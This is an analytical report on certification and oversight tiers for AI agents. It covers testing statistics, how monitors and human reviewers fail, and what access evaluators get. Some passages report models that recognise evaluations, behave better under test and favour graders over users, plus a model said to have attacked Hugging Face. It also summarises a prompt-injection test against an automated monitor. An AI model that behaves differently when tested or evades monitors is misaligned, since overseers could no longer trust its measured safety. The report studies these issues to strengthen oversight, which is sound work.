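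Self-assessment is the only tier the Act offers vendors of hiring agents, so a vendor that assesses itself is not picking the easiest of several. To show buyers that someone else has checked its oversight, it has to buy a private certificate such as AIUC-1.

The more important choice may come earlier, when a provider decides whether its system is high-risk. A provider can conclude that a system serving a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, and it can't use this exemption if the system profiles people. If its argument succeeds, it avoids the oversight requirements altogether, which gains it more than any difference between levels would.

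The Act originally applied these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Vendors and buyers should check which timetable is in force.

### No official ladder for agents

Hsu and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published standard specified how to state, in testable form, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously it may do it, and with what safeguards. The main official bodies have worked on parts of this problem.

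NIST, the US standards agency, has a general framework for managing AI risk, but the framework sets no thresholds or test scores. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative prioritizes security evaluations, agent identification, and compatibility between agents from different makers. All of these would help someone build an oversight scheme, but none is an oversight tier.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026, which doesn't award grades. The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has a separate framework called SAFR. According to Hsu and colleagues, SAFR is more prescriptive about controls on running agents than their own proposal is.

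Accredited outside bodies certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Certification means that an organisation has a sound system for managing AI, with suitable roles, policies and procedures. It does not cover how any particular agent behaves.

American banks have even less direction. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk management. Hsu, a former head of one of those agencies, and colleagues think this gave banks more flexibility but left them unsure what supervisors expect.

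### What happens when one number covers everything

CAGE-1's readiness levels mix autonomy, oversight and evidence most thoroughly. From level 2 to level 4, the agent gains more freedom to act, software controls replace human approval, and the organisation must keep better records. This works well enough for a company deciding how far to trust its own agent, but it would work badly as a product label.

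Suppose a vendor's invoice agent prepares payments for a person to approve, and an independent laboratory has spent six months confirming that the approvers catch nearly every bad payment. The agent would still be at readiness level 2, because reaching level 3 or 4 would require the vendor to let it pay some bills without approval. If buyers took a higher level to mean better supervision, they would be rewarding vendors for removing human approval.

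The AI Assurance Levels combine an audit's depth, its breadth and the auditor's independence in a single scale. Combining them is less of a problem, because all three give outsiders more reason to trust the result. But a company that wanted a level 1 audit by an auditor paid by someone else would have to move up to level 3, which involves years of access and costs in the millions.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Lowest tier | What one number combines | Status in late 2026 |
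|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | A company that develops frontier AI | Outside auditors | A short audit of one system that relies heavily on the company's statements | Depth, breadth and independence of the audit | Proposed; early pilots at level 1 |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the controls around it | Auditors that AIUC accredits | No tiers: quarterly attack tests and an annual review | No number | In use |
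| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A company's general controls and its agent | Accounting firms for SOC 2; AIUC-1 auditors for the agent | No tiers | No number | Announced in October 2026 |
| STAR for AI | A provider's controls for AI | The provider, or an outside auditor | The provider's own answers to a questionnaire | Evidence only | In use |
| CAGE-1 readiness levels | An agent in one organisation | Usually that organisation | Use in a test environment only | Autonomy, oversight and evidence | Proposed |
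| Agent Reliability Profile | An agent in one financial institution | The institution; an independent assessor at level 3 | A signed description, with no tests | Evidence only; autonomy has its own tier | Working draft |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some systems | No tiers: one set of requirements | No number | Law; the Commission has proposed later dates for high-risk systems |
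| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An accredited certification body | No tiers | No number | In use |

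## What evidence would justify a higher oversight tier?

A vendor that claims a higher oversight tier should be able to show how many harmful actions get past the people and software that supervise its agent. The hospital could measure this for its invoice agent by planting bad payments among the real ones and counting how many its clerks stop. Planted actions like these are called seeded failures.

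### Four steps for one safeguard

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out four steps that a safeguard has to climb in order. (The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a method for deciding whether an organisation should let an AI system operate.) Suppose the hospital has a rule that a clerk must approve each payment before the agent can send it. The steps would then look like this:

- **Present:** The rule exists and the hospital has a record of it. A screenshot of the settings would do.
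- **Designed:** Someone has reviewed how the rule works. The payment system itself refuses any payment without an approval, whatever the agent does, and payments wait if the approval screen breaks down.
- **Observed:** The hospital has tested its clerks with seeded failures at their normal workload, and the results meet a threshold that it set beforehand.
- **Verified:** An independent party has checked those results.

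A safeguard that misses its threshold stays at "designed", however much testing it has had. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, such as losing money that the hospital can't get back, Srivastava gives a safeguard no credit until it reaches "observed" and expects it to reach "verified".

The conditions for human approval are even stricter. Testers should measure how often clerks catch bad payments, how often they stop good ones, whether they defer to the machine and how quickly they escalate problems. If a clerk can see a payment but can't block or reverse it, the claim of human oversight fails outright. Where the harm could be serious, evidence that the clerks are doing well must come from outside their department.

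The hospital's internal audit office could count as independent if it has its own reporting line. An outside firm counts as fully external only if it does not depend commercially on the result. A laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays would have difficulty meeting that standard, although such laboratories can carry out Common Criteria evaluations.

R-BED is a proposal by one independent researcher, and its only worked example is an invented agent that issues refunds. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses. "Verified" is worth its extra cost over "observed" only if that hypothesis is true.

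### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the clerks catch every one of *n* seeded failures. They may still miss some bad payments in future. If their true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent of each other, their chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

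| Seeded failures, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Srivastava calculates the exact minimums as 29, 299 and 2,995 tests. A bound ten times as tight requires about ten times as many tests. In the refund example, 25 tests without a failure were too few to meet a 10% threshold, but 60 were enough.

The tester can allow for one miss by running 46 tests to support the 10% bound, or 473 to support the 1% bound. But the tester has to fix the number of tests and of permitted misses in advance, because otherwise a vendor could keep testing until the figures looked good.

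Large samples take a long time to collect from people. If a clerk approves 200 payments a day and one in a hundred is a test, the clerk sees two tests a day. A team of 15 clerks would need 10 working days for 300 tests and 100 working days for 3,000. Planting more tests each day would be faster, but clerks who often see bad payments will probably look harder for them than usual.

The bound also holds only for failures like the ones in the test. If all 300 seeded payments are duplicate invoices, the hospital learns nothing about whether its clerks would notice a changed bank account number. If the payments are 300 variations on ten basic frauds, and a clerk who recognises one variation of a fraud recognises them all, the hospital has in effect run ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%. A miss rate also doesn't reflect how hard the planted failures were to spot, unlike the scores that Common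 Criteria evaluators give to attacks.

A real evaluation shows how much the independence of tests can matter. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with an attacker hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models running with an automated monitor called auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario add no information, only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is about 4%. The right bound for attacks like these is probably between the two, and neither covers a new kind of attack.

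### Ten harmful actions in a million

A monitor with a high detection rate can be of little use when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a hospital's AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which produces about 10,000 flags a day. If the hospital's reviewers can check only 500 of these, chosen at random, they will find a harmful action about once every two days.

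| | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions that the monitor flags | 9.5 |
| Harmless actions that the monitor flags | About 10,000 |
| Flags that reviewers check | 500 |
| Harmful actions among the flags they check | About 0.5 |

Only about one flag in 1,050 marks a harmful action, and the reviewers check one flag in 20. The agent takes 20 harmful actions every two days, so the reviewers catch about one of them. Although the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions, the monitor and reviewers together catch less than 5%.

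Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because the reviewers would still catch only one harmful action every two days. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.04% would leave about 410 flags a day, few enough for the reviewers to check them all and find 9.5 of the ten harmful actions. Ranking the flags by how suspicious they look would also help, provided the harmful ones tend to rank high.

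The hospital could instead block every flagged action automatically, which would stop the same 9.5 harmful actions along with 10,000 legitimate ones. A coding agent can often try another approach when a monitor blocks it, but a supplier whose payment is blocked has to wait.

Srivastava calculates the share of failures stopped by multiplying three numbers: the share of failures that are detected, the share of detected failures that get a response in time, and the share of those that the response contains. A certificate that reports only the monitor's detection rate covers only the first. In this example, including the other two reduces the figure from 95% to under 5%, even on the generous assumption that reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at.

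### How well do people review agents' requests?

Most of the recent evidence comes from software developers. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention.

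A controlled study gives a better idea of how many errors people miss. A research company working for Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

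Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode and a human reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for auto mode alone, so the human reviewer added almost nothing. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. The testers and auto mode seem to have missed some of the same things.

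Any scheme that credits several safeguards at once needs evidence that they fail independently. If one safeguard misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%, multiplying the rates suggests that 2% get past both. Srivastava points out that without that evidence, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results, since it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, so a buyer can't use its 89% figure in a calculation like the one above.

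Auto mode did somewhat better against synthetic attacks from the AI evaluator Apollo Research. It missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it, compared with 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with testers. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". A monitor's detection rate depends on the test, so a certificate that gives the rate without describing the test is not very informative.

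If the hospital's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions they looked at, they would catch one about every 15 days instead of every two. They would probably do better, because they would know the monitor had already found each action suspicious. But after hundreds of false alarms in a row, they might not do much better.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers change over months. It covers 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share software.

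| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, since the agents received updates during 2025 and the study didn't directly measure code quality. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Planting known errors in the agents' code would help distinguish between them.

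Sometimes nobody reviews an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent had automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

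A vendor might present a long run of approvals as a sign that people trust its agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may also keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

However, fewer approvals do not always mean weaker supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A scheme that reserved its top tier for agents that ask about every action could therefore penalise a fairly sensible way of working. It would be better to measure how many harmful actions people stop, whether by refusing approval or by interrupting the agent.

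We can't tell from this evidence how well a hospital clerk reviews payments. A payment is easier to understand than a computer command, but clerks get tired too. The hospital would have to test its own staff.

### When a model recognises a test

A test of an agent is informative only if the agent behaves in the test as it does in normal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the main reasons that testing only a model's final version is insufficient. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI demonstrated how awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. The two companies also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as training by reinforcement learning progresses.

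If an agent can recognise tests, its measured failure rate can be lower than its real one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it takes a forbidden action in 5% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, the tests will show a rate of only 1%. The 3/*n* upper bound would also be too low. Of 300 tests without a failure, only about 60 would be informative, so the bound should be 5% instead of 1%. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind would not solve the problem, because nobody would know what share of them to discount.

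This problem is most serious when the evaluator wants to know what the agent will do under supervision. If the evaluator writes a bad payment and plants it in the clerks' queue, the agent plays no part, so what it would have noticed doesn't matter. The clerks might still recognise the test, especially if they hear about it from colleagues, and a monitor that is itself an AI model might react differently to an artificial-looking payment.

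Evaluators can reduce the problem by basing tests on real cases and by comparing an agent's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. They need access to those records. In its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research will look for attempts to subvert oversight both in evaluations and during OpenAI's own use of its models.

### Same agent, different files

Two assessors who review the same test evidence should assign the same level. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (October 2026), in *AgentStripes*, checked whether this happens under their own scheme. They found no other maturity model for agents that reported how reliably assessors assigned its levels.

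AgentStripes assigns 0 to 7 stripes to a specific released version of an agent. It rates 40 capabilities, such as whether consequential actions wait for approval, and grades the strength of the evidence separately. An agent can earn at most two stripes from documents and code alone. Three or more stripes require demonstrations of the main safety behaviours in actual runs, and the seventh also requires tests by a party independent of both the developer and the assessor.

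Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents by having panels of three AI judges read a selection of each agent's files. When a new panel read the same selection, 27 of the 30 agents kept the same level. In a group of 22 agents, only 11 kept the same level when the selection changed for most of them, which was no better than chance.

The judges typically saw 11 files from an agent that had well over 100. They could not rate 22 of the essential safeguards, in every case because the material they needed was in the release but not in the files they saw. As a result, 12 of the 30 agents had no definite level. The scheme reports a range for these agents, which is more honest than assuming that an unseen safeguard either works or doesn't exist.

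All the main judges in the experiment came from one family of AI models, and Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing early results. They used only code and documents, so they could not test how reliably judges would assign the higher levels. Despite these limits, the finding suggests that a vendor that chooses which files an assessor reads might gain or lose a level without anyone making a false statement. A scheme could guard against this by requiring the same list of evidence from every vendor and letting the assessor ask for more.

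The levels also depend on where a scheme sets its thresholds. Relaxing the minimum rating for essential safeguards by one point changed 13 of the 30 levels, while randomly varying the scoring weights and similar settings changed at most one. Naik and colleagues set these minimums by their own judgement and say the minimums still need calibration.

### What evaluators can see

The evidence an evaluator can choose from depends on how much access it has. The best-documented examples of such access come from companies that develop AI models, and range from reading a company's documents to working in its offices.

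The nonprofit evaluator METR relied partly on documents when it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with this material can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but it has to take many of the underlying facts on trust.

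**Outside testing** lets evaluators observe a model for themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models before release. These teams can find dangerous abilities, but they learn little about how the company supervises the agents it uses internally. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited written reasoning.

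**Logs** show what agents did when nobody was testing them, so they are particularly useful if models can recognise tests. According to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (凤凰网, 2026), METR read thousands of logs while investigating an out-of-control OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Logs can reveal approvals that took half a second each, but they contain only what the company chose to record.

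**Staff-like access** lets evaluators look for evidence they didn't know to ask for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced such access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

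Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, as 凤凰网 also reports. This removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a vendor pays its laboratory, although Anthropic still chose its evaluator. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

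OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Two of them show how limited "embedded" access can be:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access only to what its agreed questions require. It has the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.
- Transluce, another AI evaluator, will work on site for six weeks. It will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

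Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A tier that required only "embedded evaluators" would treat a six-week study of one topic as equal to a standing team with broad access, so the requirement would need to specify how long evaluators stay and what they may see.

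*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, meaning how closely they behave as their developers intend.

Good access does not guarantee a good evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

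An assessor of the hospital's invoice agent would need similar access to the hospital itself to read its payment logs, interview its clerks and plant test payments without warning them.

### How long does the evidence last?

An agent can change the day after a test. Brundage and colleagues, whose AI Assurance Levels grade audits of AI companies, think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

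Hsu and colleagues would give each bank's claim about an agent an expiry date and list the changes that could void or narrow it sooner, such as a model update, a new tool, wider permissions or a weaker control. AgentStripes is stricter about new versions, because any new release voids an earlier result. After 12 months, an assessor must also repeat the assessment before anyone reuses the result.

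Retesting everything after every update would be expensive, so Srivastava suggests a way to limit the work. Each piece of evidence is recorded with a list of the parts of the system it depends on. In the refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence that the agent can't complete a refund over its limit, but not the results of a drill on how quickly people detect a problem, because the drill didn't depend on the model. But many small changes can add up to a large one, and the method doesn't yet have a way to count them.

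A new approval screen, twice as many invoices or several new staff could make the old test results for the hospital's clerks unreliable, even if the model hasn't changed. A better agent could do so too, because clerks who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

### What three tiers might require

The table below illustrates how these requirements could fit together for one deployed agent. No existing scheme uses these figures. The bound applies to harmful actions that get past the whole arrangement, so a harmful action counts as missed if the monitor flags it but nobody checks the flag in time. Each tier also includes the access of the tier below.

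Human approval alone probably wouldn't reach even tier 1. The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Clerks who caught 95% of bad payments would have only about a one in five chance of catching every one in 30 tests. A hospital that wanted a higher tier would probably have to add limits in software, such as letting the agent pay only bank accounts that someone has already checked. A scheme could also accept a looser bound for actions that are easy to undo.

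| Illustrative tier | Tests | Evaluator's access | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seeded failures, none missed; the deployer runs them from a published list | Documents and settings | 10% | After 12 months, or after a major change to the agent or its oversight |
| 2 | 300 seeded failures, none missed; an independent evaluator chooses them and runs them at normal workload | Outside testing and logs | 1% | After 6 months, or after any change to the model, tools, permissions or approval screen |
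| 3 | 3,000 seeded failures, none missed; the evaluator runs them unannounced and includes kinds that the vendor has not seen | Staff-like access, with a right to publish | 0.1% | After 90 days, after any change listed for tier 2, or as soon as logs show that people approve by reflex |

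## Would oversight tiers for AI agents repeat the IT pattern?

IT vendors seldom chose the lowest tier in a scheme, but they often stopped at the lowest one their buyers would accept. This was easy because many buyers asked whether a product had a certificate, not what the certificate covered. Vendors also chose the evaluator and the scope of the evaluation, and certificates stayed valid while products changed. The same could happen with AI agents, and some of these problems would be worse.

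### What buyers ask for

Nobody seems to have published how many agents have an AIUC-1 certificate, or how many STAR for AI listings rest on self-assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 has no tiers to count. The evidence on uptake consists mainly of vendors' announcements. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it was the first AI platform in its field to obtain AIUC-1. In November BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). Both can be first because the categories are so narrow, but such announcements suggest an early market in which having any certificate sets a vendor apart. An inexpensive certificate is most worthwhile to a vendor in that kind of market.

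Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. Sensiba, which audits companies against several of these standards, tells clients that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives them a head start on AIUC-1 because some controls overlap. So vendors seem to be collecting certificates from different schemes instead of moving up the tiers of one. A buyer who counts certificates may count some controls twice.

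AIUC-1 has no tiers, but it still leaves room for doing the minimum. It has 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare. A vendor that meets only the mandatory controls presumably gets the same certificate as one that meets all 130. Meeting only those controls isn't necessarily a weak result, since some optional ones may not suit every agent. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and social harm.

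Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, says certified companies receive a full audit report and a badge for their website footer or sales material. Business buyers will probably read the report more often than shoppers scan the codes on security labels, but most people will see only the badge.

No purchasing rule or insurer seems to require a particular tier of agent oversight yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of frontier AI when they buy it, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A proposed US federal framework includes a "procurement gate", but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this gate and the framework's third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the framework doesn't state. For now, buyers of agents give vendors about as little reason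 to certify at a high tier as most buyers of IT products did.

### How a certified agent can lose its oversight

A firewall's buyer can also configure it badly, but an agent's deployer controls much of its oversight, choosing the agent's tools, its spending limit and the people who approve its actions. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and in what setting. The vendor can't submit the deployer's staff who will approve the agent's actions, such as a hospital's clerks.

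Suppose a vendor certifies its invoice agent in a configuration where a person approves every payment and the agent can pay only accounts on a fixed list. An evaluator plants 300 bad payments and none gets through, which is evidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%.

The hospital installs the agent with the same settings, but its clerks soon fall behind. In the third week the finance manager turns off approval for payments under $5,000. In the sixth week suppliers complain that it takes days to register a new bank account, so the manager lets the agent update the list itself. Both options are in the product's ordinary settings menu. The vendor has changed nothing, and its certificate is still valid.

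| | As certified | After both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices a year | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, invoices under $5,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Who checks those 80 | A clerk | Nobody |
| Can the agent pay a new account? | Only after a person adds it | Yes |
| Fraudulent invoices the hospital might pay | About 1 | Up to about 80 |

The agent may recognise some of the 80 frauds by itself, but the evaluator never measured how many it catches without a clerk. Fraudsters who learn the threshold can keep every invoice below it, and then all 100 would escape review.

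Windows NT 3.5 had a similar problem, since its C2 rating applied only to computers with the floppy drive disabled. Turning off an agent's approvals is even easier, and it looks like an improvement because the invoices get paid faster. Some Claude Code users, for example, skip all permission requests.

Certifying each deployment would close the gap between what an evaluator tests and what people use, but every hospital would then have to pay for its own evaluation. The vendor could instead lock the approval setting, though some hospitals would then buy a more flexible product. So the gap is likely to be wider for agents than it was for most IT products.

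### Certificates that age in weeks

AIUC-1's annual review and quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of IT certification, where some buyers had to choose between the current version of a product and a certified one. But according to Zeltser, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

Agents can change much faster than this. The model's supplier may update it, the vendor may add a tool, and the deployer may change a permission. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of weakening the oversight, for example because a new version splits large payments into small ones that need no approval.

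| Time between changes | Changes in a quarter | Chance that none weakened the oversight | Changes in a year | Chance that none weakened the oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 3 | 94% | 12 | 78% |
| Two weeks | 6 | 89% | 26 | 59% |
| A week | 13 | 77% | 52 | 35% |

If an agent changes weekly, an annual certificate is more likely than not to be wrong by the time it expires. Quarterly tests do much better, provided they can detect the weakness. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a recent test may be the wrong one.

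Low tiers also become more attractive when higher-tier certificates expire sooner. In the earlier model of a vendor's choice, tier 2 cost $1,000,000 and had to bring in at least $550,000 more than tier 1. If a tier 1 certificate lasts a year but a tier 2 certificate lasts six months, the vendor must pay for tier 2 twice in the first year, and the extra revenue it needs rises to $1,550,000. If the repeat evaluation costs only a quarter of the original, the extra revenue needed is $800,000. Giving deeper evaluations shorter lives, even when justified, could therefore push vendors toward shallower ones unless retesting is cheap.

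Retesting software can be quick. Once an evaluator has written 300 bad invoices, it can run them against each new version of a monitor overnight, which a laboratory can't do with the physical design of a chip. Retesting clerks takes much longer. Rapid change is a bigger problem for agents than for most IT products, but automated tests could reduce that difference.

### The White House accord

The companies that build the most capable models face the same questions about scope and evaluators. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. SpaceX signed through its AI business, xAI.

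The accord requires four layers of control, according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and deployment, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
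- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors

"As intended" presumably means as the company intended. If so, the auditor is in much the same position as a Common Criteria laboratory, which checks a product against a security target that the vendor wrote. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended.

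*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that the White House published in December. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards to audit. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one just by signing a contract.

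Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One evaluator might have helped design the controls it is assessing, while another might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks.

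Schellman sells AI assessments, as disclosed in the article, and says it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Strict rules on qualifications could bring it business and keep out some nonprofit evaluators that know more about how models behave. Desai does acknowledge that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks. Readers can easily check the criticism against the quoted text, which says only "auditor or evaluator".

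In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of these commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology.

The government can't do much to a company that breaks its promise. The task force that negotiated the deadlines has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Congress could go further. A draft bill from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification.

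The accord is still better than nothing because it gives outside evaluators access to the board, which could make their findings harder for managers to hide. But it sets a minimum without specifying how deep an assessment must be, so companies have considerable freedom to choose an easy one.

### Other plans for outside assessment

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American technology policy nonprofit, surveys current plans, including state laws, federal bills, executive actions and calls from industry. CDT's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes several basic designs. The right-hand column below, which is not CDT's, shows how each design would probably affect vendors' ability to shop for an easy evaluator, judging by what happened in IT security.

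| Design | Could a vendor choose an easy evaluator? |
|---|---|
| Independent audits of certain uses of AI | Yes, unless the law says who appoints the auditor |
| Many private organisations that certify models against specific claims | Yes, and they would compete for its business |
| One independent or semi-independent body that runs the tests | No, but the industry might influence the body |
| A government body that approves systems before release | No, but the body might lack staff or face political pressure |
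| Outside assessors working inside AI companies | Yes, if the company picks them and sets the terms |

Industry leaders have shown interest in a single testing body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. If there were only one body, a company could not take its model to a more lenient one. But the body would still need some independence from the companies it tests.

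CDT warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so even mandatory audits may achieve little if they cover too small a part of the problem.

Letting vendors choose their evaluator is at least as serious a problem for agents as it was under the Common Criteria. An AIUC-1 applicant chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a vendor can't shop around for easier ones. But AIUC also issues the certificates, while under the Common Criteria a separate certification body issues them.

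### Why agents might turn out differently

Several forces could push agent vendors above the minimum, and some of them were weaker in IT security.

Liability may be one of them. When an invoice agent pays a fraudster, there is usually a record of the amount, the time and the settings in force. It is much harder to trace a loss to a weakness in a particular chip. If the hospital's contract makes the vendor repay money that its agent wrongly sends, the vendor has its own reason to pay for a deeper examination. Vendors will try to exclude such losses, and the hospital's change of settings would give them a good argument.

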